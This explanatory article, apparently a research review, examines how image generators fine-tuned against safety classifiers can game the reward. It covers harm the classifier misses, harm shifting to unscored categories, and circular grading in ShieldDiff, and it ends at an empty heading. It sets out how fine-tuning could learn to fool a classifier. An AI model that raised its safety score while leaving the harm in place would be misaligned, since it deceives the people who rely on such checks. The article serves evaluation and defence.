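# Detecting safety-reward gaming in image generators with held-out judges and human audits

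## Training an image generator against a safety classifier, and how it can game the score

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written description (the prompt) into a picture. Stable Diffusion, the open generator that most researchers in this area study, was trained on more than 2.3 billion captioned images from the web. The dataset's creators labelled images they suspected were inappropriate, but neither they nor the makers of Stable Diffusion removed them. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) showed that the model produces nudity, gore and other harmful content, sometimes for prompts that contain no harmful word.

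One remedy is to fine-tune the finished generator, or train it a little further, against a safety classifier. The classifier is a second program that scores how likely an image is to be harmful. Fine-tuning changes the generator to increase a safety reward based on this score. But the classifier is a stand-in for human judgement, and it can give a harmful image a low score. Gaming means increasing the safety reward without a matching fall in the harm that people would see in the images.

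Researchers can expose gaming by scoring the images with a judge that played no part in training, having people rate a sample, or tracking how far the training score drifts from outside measures of harm during fine-tuning.

### From noise to an image

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. In its original training, a program adds random noise to real images and the network learns to predict that noise. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise. At each step, the network, guided by the prompt c, estimates the noise in the current image xₜ, and the program removes a little of it. After perhaps fifty steps, the result is the finished image x₀.

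In the version relevant here, each step also adds a little randomness by drawing the next image, xₜ₋₁, from a bell curve centred on the network's prediction. The probability of one such draw is easy to compute, but standard reinforcement learning (learning from trial and score) had been hard to apply to these models because the probability of a whole finished image is hard to compute.

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, got round the difficulty by treating every denoising step as a separate decision. Their method, denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), repeats a short loop. The generator produces a batch of 256 images and a scorer gives each one a number, the reward r. The program compares each reward with the running average for the same prompt. It then adjusts the network's weights so that the steps behind above-average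 images become more probable and the steps behind below-average images less so. The altered generator produces the next batch. In symbols, the weights move along

gradient of the average reward = average of [ r(x₀, c) × Σₜ ∇ log Pr(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) ]

where ∇ log Pr is the change to the weights that would make a given step more probable, and the reward sets how strongly to apply it. This is a policy gradient. *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (2025) still starts from the same formula, and studies it next to GRPO, a close relative that compares each image with others from the same prompt.

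The formula doesn't depend on what the scorer measures, so the scorer can be a safety classifier. *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (Vysotskyi, Kohut and colleagues, 2026) uses the simplest safety reward, which is one minus the probability of sexual content that a public detector assigns to the image. *ForceForget* (Han and Li, 2026) uses a classifier with several classes and takes a weighted sum of two of its outputs, where "Neutral" raises the reward and "Porn" lowers it. Its training prompts are bare words such as "nudity" and "erotic".

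DDPO uses only the scorer's output. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) also uses the scorer's gradient, which can be computed if the scorer is a neural network and gives the direction in which each pixel would have to change to raise the score. The method carries the gradient back through the decoder and the denoising steps to the generator's weights. Going back through only the last step worked better than going through all fifty. On a reward for attractive images, the method was more than 200 times faster than DDPO.

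The difference probably matters for gaming. A policy gradient can only reinforce images that the generator already produces, so the generator must first produce, by chance, an image that the classifier wrongly passes. A method that uses the classifier's own gradient can compute directly which changes to an image would fool the classifier, much as an attacker would. Neither Black and colleagues nor Clark and colleagues compared the two approaches on a safety classifier, so this is an inference from how the methods work.

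### Why the score can fall while the harm stays

Suppose we generate images from a fixed set of prompts. Let h be the share of images that people judge harmful under a written definition, p the share that the training classifier flags, and q the share that a held-out judge flags. These are harm rates under different definitions. A held-out judge is a classifier or vision-language model that nobody used in training or in choosing which checkpoint (saved version of the weights) to release. Gaming is a fall in p without a matching fall in h. The held-out gap is q − p, measured on the same images.

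Two properties of a judge connect these rates. Its sensitivity is the share of truly harmful images that it flags, and its specificity is the share of truly harmless images that it passes. For the training classifier,

p = sensitivity × h + (1 − specificity) × (1 − h)

The first part counts harmful images that the classifier catches and the second counts false alarms. So p can fall because h falls. It can also fall because sensitivity falls, with h exactly where it was. (It can fall a little through rising specificity as well, but only until the false alarms run out.)

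A classifier's sensitivity is an average over the images used to measure it, and fine-tuning changes the images the generator produces. A harmful image that the classifier misses earns the same high reward as a harmless one, and the update reinforces both. A sensitivity of, for example, 90% on ordinary photographs, or on the generator's output before fine-tuning, may therefore not hold after thousands of updates have moved the generator towards whatever the classifier passes.

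False alarms have the opposite effect, keeping the measured rate of inappropriate images above zero even when every image is harmless. Schramowski and colleagues counted an image as inappropriate if either Q16, which labels many kinds of harm, or a second, narrower classifier flagged it. Under the strongest setting of their safety method, 9% of images still counted as inappropriate. They took most of these to be harmless and put the false-positive rate at about 9%, which would mean a specificity of about 91%. This estimate assumes that the strongest setting had removed nearly all inappropriate content, and it was not based on human ratings.

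### Four outcomes behind one falling number

Reward fine-tuning can remove the harm from a generator's images, as the developer wants. Clark and colleagues trained a generator to lower an object detector's score for people, using a prompt for a farmers' market. Most images had people in the background before fine-tuning, and afterwards they showed only vegetables.

**The image stays harmful, but the classifier labels it safe.** Clark and colleagues also rewarded a generator for images of a mouse that a standard image classifier would label "cat". The fine-tuned model put cat-like textures on the animals but left their shapes mostly unchanged, so a person would still recognise a mouse. Black and colleagues found a similar problem by accident. They rewarded images for showing the right number of animals, as described by a vision-language model. The generator began to write the number into the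 picture instead, for instance "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. Neither experiment involved safety, but a generator rewarded for the label "safe" could fool a safety classifier in the same way.

**The image is broken or has nothing to do with the prompt.** When Black and colleagues rewarded images that are hard to compress, their generator ended up producing noise. When Clark and colleagues rewarded attractive images, theirs collapsed to near-copies of one high-scoring picture. A blurred or irrelevant image will usually pass a nudity classifier. Han and Li warn that a safety reward alone may push a generator towards arbitrary content, since the classifier detects only a limited range of things. They therefore add a second reward. A captioning program describes each image, a filter removes the sexual words, and the reward measures how well the image fits the remaining caption. They also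 add a fixed target, "a photo of person wearing cloth", to keep later training from drifting.

**The harm can move to a kind that the classifier does not score.** Han and Li's safety reward has no term for violence, so it would rise if the generator replaced an image of a naked body with one of a wounded body. The generator won't necessarily do this, because a nudity classifier doesn't push it towards gore and only fails to prevent it.

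Harm that the classifier misses and harm that moves both count as gaming, because people would still see harm in the images. Broken images are a different failure, in which the harm really has fallen but the generator has become less useful. The literature often calls all of these reward hacking, which *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines as reward scores rising while people judge the images to be of lower quality or to have undesirable patterns. The narrower term "gaming" is more useful for safety, since a measure of how well images fit their prompts will catch broken images but may well miss gaming. A fine-tuned model can show several of these outcomes at once.

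In an invented example, a generator produces 1,000 images, of which 300 are harmful, all because of nudity. The training classifier starts with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, while the held-out judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. In every row of the table, fine-tuning then reduces the number of images the training classifier flags from 305 to 101.

| Generator | Training classifier flags (p) | Held-out judge flags (q) | Held-out gap (q − p) | People judge harmful (h) | Images that fit the prompt |
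|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 305 | 310 | 5 | 300 | 900 |
| Harm removed | 101 | 142 | 41 | 60 | 880 |
| Harm missed by the classifier | 101 | 310 | 209 | 300 | 890 |
| Images broken | 101 | 142 | 41 | 60 | 250 |
| Harm moved to violence, judge covers violence | 101 | 310 | 209 | 300 | 880 |
| Harm moved to violence, judge covers only nudity | 101 | 142 | 41 | 300 | 880 |

The safety reward does not distinguish between these generators. The held-out gap reveals the missed harm if the held-out judge does not share the training classifier's blind spot. It reveals the moved harm only if the judge's definition of harm is broad enough. In the last row, every automatic number matches the row where the harm is gone, and only the human audit shows a difference.

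Note also the gap of 41 in the "harm removed" row, where nothing has gone wrong. With 940 harmless images to judge, the held-out judge raises 94 false alarms and the training classifier 47. A gap that widens a little during training is therefore weak evidence of gaming until someone has allowed for each judge's errors. Rearranging the earlier formula does this:

h = (flagged share − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

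For the held-out judge, a flagged share of 14.2% gives a corrected estimate of (0.142 − 0.10) / 0.70, or 6%, and a flagged share of 31% gives 30%. Both estimates are right wherever the judge covers the harm. The same correction applied to the training classifier gives 6% in every row after fine-tuning, even where the true share is 30%, because it uses a sensitivity that no longer holds.

### The prompts and the checks

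These rates all depend on the prompts. The standard set is I2P (inappropriate image prompts), which Schramowski and colleagues released with their method. They chose 26 keywords covering hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. For each keyword, they collected the prompts behind up to 250 images on Lexica, a searchable collection of what real users had typed into Stable Diffusion. Removing duplicates left 4,703 prompts. Only 1.5% of them are toxically worded, so a filter on bad words would stop very few. Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated ten images per prompt, and the two classifiers flagged 39% of them. The rate ranged from 34% for harassment and illegal activity to 52% for shocking images.

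Later work often uses I2P only to measure nudity. Researchers run the prompts through a generator and count the body parts that NudeNet, an open nudity detector, finds at a confidence threshold of 0.6. This leaves most of the seven kinds of harm unmeasured. The counts are also hard to compare across papers. At the same threshold, for the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4, Vysotskyi and colleagues list 743 detections and *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) reports 646. Since one image can contain several detections, neither number converts directly into a harm rate.

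Scoring with a held-out judge takes the least effort of the three checks. Vysotskyi and colleagues trained against one detector and tested with another, NudeNet, which found 40 body parts in the fine-tuned model's images. That is decent evidence against the simplest kind of gaming, where images exploit a quirk of one detector. It doesn't show much about whether harm has moved to other kinds of content, because both detectors look for sexual content. The researchers acknowledge that a poor detector may reward images that fool it while still containing the concept, and they suggest human evaluation as a further safeguard. A vision-language judge, which checks an image against a written policy, can cover more kinds of harm than a nudity detector.

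In a human audit, people rate a sample of the images under a written definition of harm, which estimates h directly. This is the only one of the three checks that does not depend on another model's blind spots, but it is slow, raters may disagree, and a small sample gives only a rough estimate.

The remaining check repeats the outside measurement at several points in training to show when the scores diverge. Black and colleagues did a version of this, training on one measure of image quality and testing with another. For the prompt "four wolves in the park", the outside score began to drop within 25,000 queries to the reward. Ba and colleagues report a fuller series of measurements for a generator fine-tuned on the score from CLIP, a model that places images and texts in one vector space and so measures how well a picture fits its prompt. After 400 steps the CLIP score had risen by 7.27%,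 while two scores built to predict human preference had fallen by 2.78% and 4.38%. Another outside score, which Ba and colleagues group with CLIP as a measure of fit between image and text, had risen by 6.16%, so tracking it alone would not have revealed the drop in the preference scores.

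## ShieldDiff: the nudity detector that trained the model also graded it

In *ShieldDiff*, Han, Mohamed and Li (2024) used a single detector, NudeNet, both to train their generator and to test it, unlike Vysotskyi and colleagues. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 to lower its NudeNet scores, and their main safety result was how rarely NudeNet found nudity in the new model's images. This evaluation is circular. With NudeNet in both roles, p and q are the same number, so the held-out gap is zero whatever the images contain. The paper appeared in October 2024 and its base model is older, so it is useful today as a clear example of the problem rather than as a current method.

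### How body-part scores become a reward

NudeNet uses YOLOv8, a general-purpose object detector that processes the whole image in one pass. The documentation for notAI.tech's *NudeNet* lists 18 labels: nine for exposed body parts, seven for covered parts and two for faces. For each part it finds, the detector returns a label, a confidence score and the position of a box around the part. In one example from the documentation, it detects an exposed belly with a confidence of 0.80 and a woman's face with a confidence of 0.79.

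Users of NudeNet have to choose which of its labels make an image unsafe. A July 2024 version of *ShieldDiff* lists five that count as unsafe in both training and the experiments: exposed buttocks, anus, female breasts, female genitalia and male genitalia.

During training, the generator produces an image and NudeNet scores it. The researchers weight each part's score by how revealing they consider that part to be. They also add a CLIP score. In outline,

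reward = CLIP score − Σ (weight of part × NudeNet score for part)

ShieldDiff then trains the generator on this reward with DDPO. The CLIP term is meant to keep the generator following its prompts. When the generator was trained on the nudity term alone, its images lost quality and drifted from the prompts.

### The results

Han and colleagues tested ShieldDiff on three sets of prompts: the 931 I2P prompts related to sex, prompts from DiffusionDB (a large collection of Stable Diffusion prompts and images) that scored high for sexual content, and a list of extremely explicit keywords. An image counts as unsafe if NudeNet finds at least one of the five parts. The "nudity removal rate" is the share of images in which it finds none.

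The table compares ShieldDiff with four other methods. ESD and SalUn fine-tune the generator without a detector's score. SafeGen trains the generator to turn sexual images into masked ones, and Safe Latent Diffusion steers each image away from unsafe content during generation. The last two columns use captions from COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs. FID compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones, and a lower score is better.

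| Generator | Removal rate, I2P sexual | Removal rate, DiffusionDB | Removal rate, keyword list | CLIP score, I2P sexual | CLIP score, COCO | FID, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched Stable Diffusion v1.4 | not given | not given | not given | 27.28 | 26.39 | 19.6 |
| ShieldDiff | 97.8% | 97.6% | 97.73% | 26.05 | 26.25 | 24.6 |
| SalUn | 100% | 99.91% | 100% | 19.07 | 23.37 | 38.2 |
| ESD | 99.14% | 98.65% | 100% | 24.39 | 25.09 | 21.2 |
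| Safe Latent Diffusion (strongest) | 97.1% | 97.3% | 95.80% | 22.64 | 23.61 | 36.0 |
| SafeGen | 83.3% | 86.82% | 98.45% | 24.18 | 26.37 | 20.6 |

The name "removal rate" is a little misleading, because the paper's definition counts an image that would never have contained nudity as a success. A rate of 97.8% means that NudeNet flagged 2.2% of the images, or about 20 if each of the 931 prompts produced one image. The table doesn't show how much nudity fell, because it has no figure for the untouched model.

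The removal-rate columns also mix two kinds of evidence, because NudeNet is a held-out judge for SalUn and ESD but the training classifier for ShieldDiff. SalUn and ESD still score higher than ShieldDiff on all three sets, so a rate close to 100% isn't suspicious in itself. But ShieldDiff's 97.8% is weaker evidence than the same rate would be for SalUn.

SalUn's perfect score has a different problem. The nudity really is gone, but the images often have little to do with the prompt. SalUn's CLIP score on the sexual prompts is 19.07, against 27.28 for the untouched model, and Han and colleagues explain that it often produces "some random person fully clothed no matter what the prompt is". Its FID is also the worst in the table, yet the removal rate alone would have ranked it first. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) still warns that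 a low flag rate doesn't establish that the scene remains relevant.

### Why the CLIP score does not reveal missed nudity

The CLIP score measures how closely the vectors for the prompt and the image point in the same direction. A random clothed person matches a detailed prompt poorly, which lowers the score, but a nude image matches a prompt that asks for nudity well. The untouched model, which wasn't trained to avoid nudity, has the highest CLIP score in the table on the sexual prompts. One would expect ShieldDiff's score of 26.05 if the generator kept the scene and added clothes, but also if it kept the nudity in a form that NudeNet misses.

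In the July version of the paper, the table marks a lower CLIP score on the sexual prompts as better, because earlier papers had taken a poor match with an unsafe prompt as a sign that the nudity was gone. The October version argues against this and treats a higher score as better. I think the October reading makes more sense for spotting irrelevant images, but under either reading, the score doesn't distinguish a clothed image from a nude one that the detector missed.

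Han and colleagues also propose a combined measure, which they call NRLSA:

NRLSA = (1 − highest NudeNet score among the unsafe parts) × CLIP score

ShieldDiff ranks first on NRLSA for I2P and DiffusionDB, but fourth on the keyword list. NRLSA combines the same two scores as the reward, from NudeNet and CLIP, so it also fails to penalize nudity that NudeNet misses. Suppose NudeNet gives zero to both an image of a clothed person with a CLIP score of 26 and a nude with a CLIP score of 28. The nude gets the better NRLSA, 28 against 26.

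The CLIP score is also circular, because it was part of the reward too. When Clark and colleagues briefly tried a reward made only of CLIP similarity, using the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes", the CLIP score rose but image quality got worse after many steps. FID is a more independent check on ShieldDiff, since it was not in the reward and doesn't depend on CLIP. It worsened from 19.6 to 24.6, which suggests some loss of quality on ordinary prompts, though SalUn's FID was much worse at 38.2. Han and colleagues also report a higher aesthetic score than the untouched model's, but that score comes from a small model built on CLIP.

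### How much nudity could NudeNet have missed?

ShieldDiff's figures fit two of the four outcomes about equally well: the generator removed the harm, or the classifier missed it. They also don't rule out that the harm moved to another kind of image. The detector would pass a clothed sexual scene, because covered body parts don't count, and it would pass a violent scene without nudity.

NudeNet would have to fail badly for the gaming to be serious. If we ignore false alarms, the true share of nude images is the flagged share, 2.2%, divided by NudeNet's sensitivity on the fine-tuned model's images. The true share would be 2.4% at a sensitivity of 90% and 4.4% at 50%. It would reach 22% only if NudeNet missed nine nude images in ten.

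That seems unlikely, and one of the paper's experiments counts against it. The researchers generated 800 images from the prompt "a photo of a nude person" and gave them to the fine-tuned model as starting points for new images. NudeNet's scores for the nudity classes, summed over each new image, averaged 1.29, while the July version reports 0.03 for images made from the I2P text prompts. NudeNet could therefore still detect nudity in this model's output, at least when part of a nude picture survived from the input. This is weak evidence, because an image made from a text prompt could look quite different.

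A second detector, or people looking at the images that NudeNet passed, could directly check whether NudeNet had missed any nudity, but the paper's main text reports neither. In a test using SneakyPrompt, an attack that rewrites prompts to get around safety measures, NudeNet flagged 3.3% of ShieldDiff's images, compared with 6.8% for Safe Latent Diffusion and 18.7% for SafeGen. Han and colleagues did inspect the flagged images by hand, and judged every one to be a false alarm.

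This inspection is evidence about NudeNet's specificity but not its sensitivity, because any nudity the detector missed would be among the 96.7% of images it didn't flag. It also suggests that the flag rate had reached its floor. If harmless images alone can produce a rate of 3.3%, the 2.2% on I2P might be all false alarms, although the two prompt sets differ. In July, *ShieldDiff* described NudeNet as a conservative classifier with few false positives. That should have raised concern about misses, since a detector that flags few images usually misses more nudity.

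*Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) later tested a "Nude Detector", probably NudeNet, whose main program has that name. The researchers hand-picked images in which nudity was easy to recognise and paired them with harmless ones. The detector still missed some nudity and raised false alarms, with an overall accuracy of only 68% to 73.33%.

### Swimsuits with nobody in them

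When the detector misses harmful images, the generator can keep producing them. False alarms lower the reward for harmless images, which can push the generator away from those too.

Clark and colleagues fine-tuned a generator in 2023 with feedback from a classifier for sexual and other unsafe content. For the prompt "swimsuit", the model mostly produced people wearing swimsuits before fine-tuning, and afterwards it produced swimsuits laid flat. The paper presents this as a safety improvement. It gives no numbers for the experiment and no score from an outside judge.

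This is arguably a success, because both kinds of picture fit the ambiguous prompt and the researchers wanted the generator to prefer the safer one. It also isn't gaming, because a person would find no nudity in the new images.

But a person in a swimsuit isn't harmful under most definitions, so there may have been little harm to remove. The generator raised its reward by leaving people out, which is avoidance. A prompt that requires a person, such as "a swimmer on the starting block", would show whether this matters. If the swimmer disappears, the fine-tuning has damaged the model, but if the swimmer appears in an ordinary swimsuit, the flat swimsuits are just a cautious reading of a vague word. Clark and colleagues don't report such a test.

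None of the scores in the ShieldDiff table would be a reliable guide here. A nudity detector passes an image of a flat swimsuit, and CLIP should give it a high match score for the word "swimsuit". Prompt-match scores reveal when images don't fit the prompt, but they can miss when a generator has started producing a narrower range of images for a prompt.

A reward based on NudeNet could plausibly cause the same kind of avoidance. *VisualErase* (2026) lists harmless things that NudeNet flags, including blur, male torsos, covered people, armour and puppets. In two attack tests, NudeNet counted 19.5% and 30.5% of the attacks as successful, while a stricter check for recognisable anatomy counted none. On a set of 83 images, the stricter check raised no false alarms but missed four of the 19 positives.

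### Why researchers keep using NudeNet

The main argument for a standard detector is that a removal rate means little unless readers can compare it with the rates of other methods. If every paper used a different judge, readers couldn't tell whether a new method was better or its judge more lenient. *TEA* (2026) uses NudeNet in its main experiments so that readers can compare the results with earlier work, even though NudeNet disagreed sharply with LlavaGuard, a vision-language judge, on images from FLUX.1-dev, a newer generator. For one set of adversarial prompts, NudeNet flagged 67.90% of the images, while LlavaGuard rated only 11.50% of the same images unsafe.

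Grading with NudeNet remains very common. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) calls it the standard evaluator for this kind of work, though the paper's own main measure is a vision-language judge because of NudeNet's limitations on synthetic images. *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) and *Erasing Undesirable Influence* (Wu, 2025) both used NudeNet to measure nudity. In 2026, so did *ScaleErasure*, *GEM*, *Beyond Text Prompts*, *SHIFT* and many others.

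Results are less comparable across papers than the shared name suggests, because papers use different confidence thresholds and count different body parts. *GEM*, *Beyond Text Prompts* and *SHIFT* count a detection when its confidence exceeds 0.6. *VisualErase* sets the threshold at 0.45, and *Example-Based Spatial Guidance* raises it to 0.8 to reduce false alarms.

Using NudeNet as a metric is circular only if NudeNet also shaped the training. Wu, for instance, fine-tuned on about 800 images generated from prompts such as "naked" and "a person wearing clothes", with no detector score as a reward, and then ran NudeNet on images from the full I2P set. The strict form of the problem, where one detector supplies both the training signal and the headline result, seems much rarer than the use of NudeNet in general.

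A detector can also shape training without supplying a reward. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) used a frozen classifier to find random starting noise that still led a supposedly cleaned generator to produce nudity, and gave those cases more weight in training. The stated goal was to lower that classifier's confidence that nudity was present, so a fair test needs a different detector.

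## A 2026 safety policy re-tested with a classifier kept out of training

In *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026), Han and Lee ran the check that ShieldDiff lacked. They trained a safety method against two detectors, one of them NudeNet, then scored its images with a third classifier, Q16, to rule out circularity. The harm rate fell slightly more under Q16 than under the training detectors, which is the opposite of what gaming would normally produce. But an odd regularity in the published numbers makes it hard to tell how much Q16 adds.

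### A small network that steers a frozen generator

Han and Lee add a policy network of about 0.8 million parameters without changing the generator's weights. The network monitors the image as it forms and sets how strongly to intervene. In their setup, Stable Diffusion v1.5 takes 50 denoising steps, and the policy acts at every fifth step, nine times per image.

At each of these points, the generator predicts the noise with the user's prompt, with no prompt, and with a prompt that describes unsafe content. The program compares the three predictions to find the changes that the user's prompt and the unsafe prompt both push for. These make up an unsafe direction, d. The policy picks a strength a between 0 and 1, and the program subtracts that much of d:

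new noise prediction = usual prediction − 3 × a × d

The policy learns from a harm score that combines NudeNet with OpenAI's moderation model, a general classifier for harmful content:

harm score = 0.4 × NudeNet score + 0.6 × moderation score

An image counts as harmful if its score exceeds 0.5. NudeNet contributes at most 0.4 to the score, so it can't classify an image as harmful by itself.

Running both detectors at every intervention would be slow, so Han and Lee trained a probe, an even smaller network that estimates the harm score from the half-finished image. The probe learned to copy the two detectors on 5,000 runs of the untouched generator. During training, the policy earns a reward whenever the probe's estimate falls, minus small penalties for strong interventions and for straying from the original image. The full detectors then score the finished image:

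final reward = aesthetic score − harm score + 0.5 × CLIP score

The policy can still game the safety reward when the generator is frozen. If a weak intervention leaves a nude figure that both detectors miss, the policy gets the same safety reward as it would for a stronger intervention that clothed the figure, and a smaller penalty for intervening. The policy could also learn to exploit the probe's errors.

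The policy probably has less room to game the safety reward than a fine-tuned model does. It chooses only nine numbers per image, while fine-tuning can change the generator's weights in ways that create new textures or shapes. This is an inference from the design, since Han and Lee don't compare the two approaches on gaming.

### The same comparison under Q16

Han and Lee tested the policy on 647 I2P prompts covering all seven kinds of harm, none of them used in training, and on versions of the prompts rewritten to get past safety measures. Each cell in the table below gives the harm rate under the training detectors, followed by the rate under Q16. SAFREE, PurifyGen, UCE and RECE are other published safety methods.

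| Method | v1.5, ordinary prompts | v1.5, rewritten | v2.0, ordinary | v2.0, rewritten | v3.0, ordinary | v3.0, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched generator | 0.41 / 0.43 | 0.49 / 0.51 | 0.42 / 0.44 | 0.47 / 0.49 | 0.44 / 0.45 | 0.52 / 0.53 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion (strongest) | 0.23 / 0.25 | 0.20 / 0.22 | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.21 / 0.23 | 0.24 / 0.23 | 0.25 / 0.24 |
| SAFREE | 0.21 / 0.23 | 0.20 / 0.22 | 0.20 / 0.22 | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.23 / 0.22 | 0.23 / 0.21 |
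| PurifyGen | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.21 / 0.23 | 0.23 / 0.25 | 0.22 / 0.24 | not tested | not tested |
| UCE | 0.23 / 0.25 | 0.30 / 0.32 | 0.23 / 0.25 | 0.27 / 0.29 | not tested | not tested |
| RECE | 0.31 / 0.33 | 0.30 / 0.32 | 0.29 / 0.31 | 0.31 / 0.33 | not tested | not tested |
| Han and Lee's policy | 0.21 / 0.20 | 0.17 / 0.18 | 0.19 / 0.18 | 0.20 / 0.19 | 0.23 / 0.22 | 0.19 / 0.18 |

On ordinary prompts with v1.5, the policy lowered the harm rate by 20 percentage points under the training detectors and by 23 under Q16. The held-out gap (Q16's rate minus the training detectors' rate) therefore went from plus two points to minus one. The drop was one to three points larger under Q16 in all six columns.

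Han and Lee also report the highest harm score in a random batch of 25 images, averaged over many batches. For v1.5 on ordinary prompts, this average fell from 0.95 to 0.68 under the training detectors and from 0.96 to 0.67 under Q16. The policy reduces harm but is far from removing it, since both judges still flag about one image in five.

The improvement doesn't seem to come from broken images. On v1.5, FID, which was not part of the reward, rose from 14.43 to 15.76. The other safety methods all caused a larger loss of quality.

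The main figure of 0.21 is uncertain. A later table, where Han and Lee remove parts of the method one at a time, gives 0.19 for the complete method in the same setting, and their rates for the seven kinds of harm also average about 0.19. The policy easily beats the untouched generator at either rate, but under the training detectors it beats SAFREE at 0.19 and only ties with it at 0.21.

### How Q16 labels an image

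*Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting, 2022) introduced Q16 to help people screen large image datasets. It is named after question 16 of a standard questionnaire for documenting datasets, which asks whether any of the data "might be offensive, insulting, threatening, or might otherwise cause anxiety".

Q16 uses CLIP without changing its weights. CLIP can compare an image with sentences such as "This image is about something negative" and "This image is about something positive", but when the researchers tried this, the handwritten sentences were poor at picking out inappropriate images. They therefore replaced the two sentences with two vectors and adjusted these on labelled photographs. To classify a new image, Q16 computes the image's CLIP vector and checks which of the two learned vectors is closer to it in direction.

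The photographs came from *The Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID)* (Crone, Bode and colleagues, 2018), a collection assembled for research in moral psychology. In total, 2,716 people rated 2,941 photographs for moral wrongness and other qualities. For Q16, photographs with an average rating below 2.5 counted as inappropriate and those above 3.5 as acceptable. The best version classified 96.3% correctly in cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the data for testing. That figure excludes the ambiguous photographs between those thresholds and covers only real photographs, so it doesn't establish how accurate Q16 is on generated images.

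Q16, a classifier trained on moral ratings, flags very different things from a nudity detector. It flagged 40,501 of ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million photographs, most often gas masks, guillotines and revolvers. It also found swastikas, dead animals and people making insulting gestures. Its creators wanted it to flag too much rather than too little, and asked people to check the results. They also warned that what it flags as inappropriate may mostly reflect the views of the people who collected and rated the photographs. The collectors were mainly from the United States.

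Researchers often use Q16 together with NudeNet. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) uses Q16 as a second signal, while *SHIFT* counts an I2P image as inappropriate if either classifier flags it. If a generator was trained against NudeNet, this combined rate doesn't show the gap between its results on NudeNet and on the held-out Q16.

### What makes a second judge independent

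A judge kept out of training can still make the same mistakes as the judge used in training. Their mistakes are more likely to differ if the two judges have different architectures, training images, labels and definitions of harm.

Han and Lee call Q16 structurally independent of both training detectors. That seems fair on architecture, because NudeNet draws boxes around body parts, while Q16 compares one vector for the whole image with two others. NudeNet also learned from body-part labels and Q16 from moral ratings. The training images are harder to compare. CLIP learned from more than 400 million images and captions, and Han and Lee don't discuss what the other two models learned from.

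The two classifiers' definitions of harm only partly overlap. According to OpenAI, its current moderation model can score images for sexual content, violence and self-harm, but gives any image submitted without text a zero for hate and harassment. Q16 has flagged hate symbols in photographs, so it could catch some of the harm that had shifted into hateful imagery.

It isn't certain that Han and Lee used this model, however. They say they accessed "text-moderation-latest" in February 2026, but OpenAI's documentation for *text-moderation* lists images as unsupported, and its *Deprecations* page gives a shutdown date of 27 October 2025. They probably used the newer model, which OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* describes as based on GPT-4o, and recorded the wrong name. But this detector supplies 60% of the weight in the harm score, so the uncertainty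 affects any claim that Q16 is independent of it.

The Q16 result is also harder to interpret because Q16 uses CLIP. Q16 played no part in the reward, but the reward included a CLIP score and an aesthetic score from a simple model on top of CLIP. Rewarding attractive images might move them away from Q16's "inappropriate" vector without reducing their harmfulness by as much, which could explain why the drop was larger under Q16. Han and Lee trained a version without the final reward, which contains both CLIP-based terms. It scored 0.22 under the training detectors on ordinary prompts, but they don't report its Q16 score, which would help to test this explanation.

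Research on judges that grade text suggests that using a judge with a different architecture offers limited protection against shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two kinds of judge and found that their errors were correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models that were individually accurate, came from the same developer or shared a base architecture. The size of these correlations may differ for image classifiers.

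### How shared errors weaken the check

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) measures shared error by comparing how often two judges give the same answer on items with a known true label with how often they would do so if they were independent. Dividing this difference by its largest possible value, when both judges have the same miss rate m, gives a correlation ρ. Then, among harmful images,

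share that both judges miss = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

Suppose the training classifier and the held-out judge each normally miss 20% of harmful images. If their errors are independent, both miss 4%. If the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.5, both miss 12%, so the held-out judge misses 60% of the harmful images that get past the training classifier, which are the images that gaming produces.

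In an extreme hypothetical case, a generator makes 300 harmful images before training, and the held-out judge flags 240 of them. After training, it makes 300 equally harmful images, all of a kind the training classifier misses, so that classifier flags none if we ignore false alarms.

| Correlation between the judges' errors (ρ) | Share of these images the held-out judge misses | Images it still flags, out of 300 |
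|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 240 |
| 0.21 | 37% | 190 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 120 |
| 1 | 100% | 0 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the held-out rate halves even though the amount of harm is unchanged. Someone who saw only that rate could conclude that the training had worked fairly well.

The value of 0.21 comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which measured the average correlation between the errors of ten language-model judges. It found that the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The usual formula for correlated measurements gives the same result: 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5.

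In this simple model, gaming lowers the held-out rate by ρ times the drop in the training rate. If the 20-point drop in Han and Lee's training rate were entirely due to gaming and ρ were 0.5, the Q16 rate would have fallen by about 10 points, but it fell by 23. Taken at face value, this is good evidence that much of the improvement is real, unless Q16 shares nearly all of the training detectors' errors.

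### A constant difference of two points

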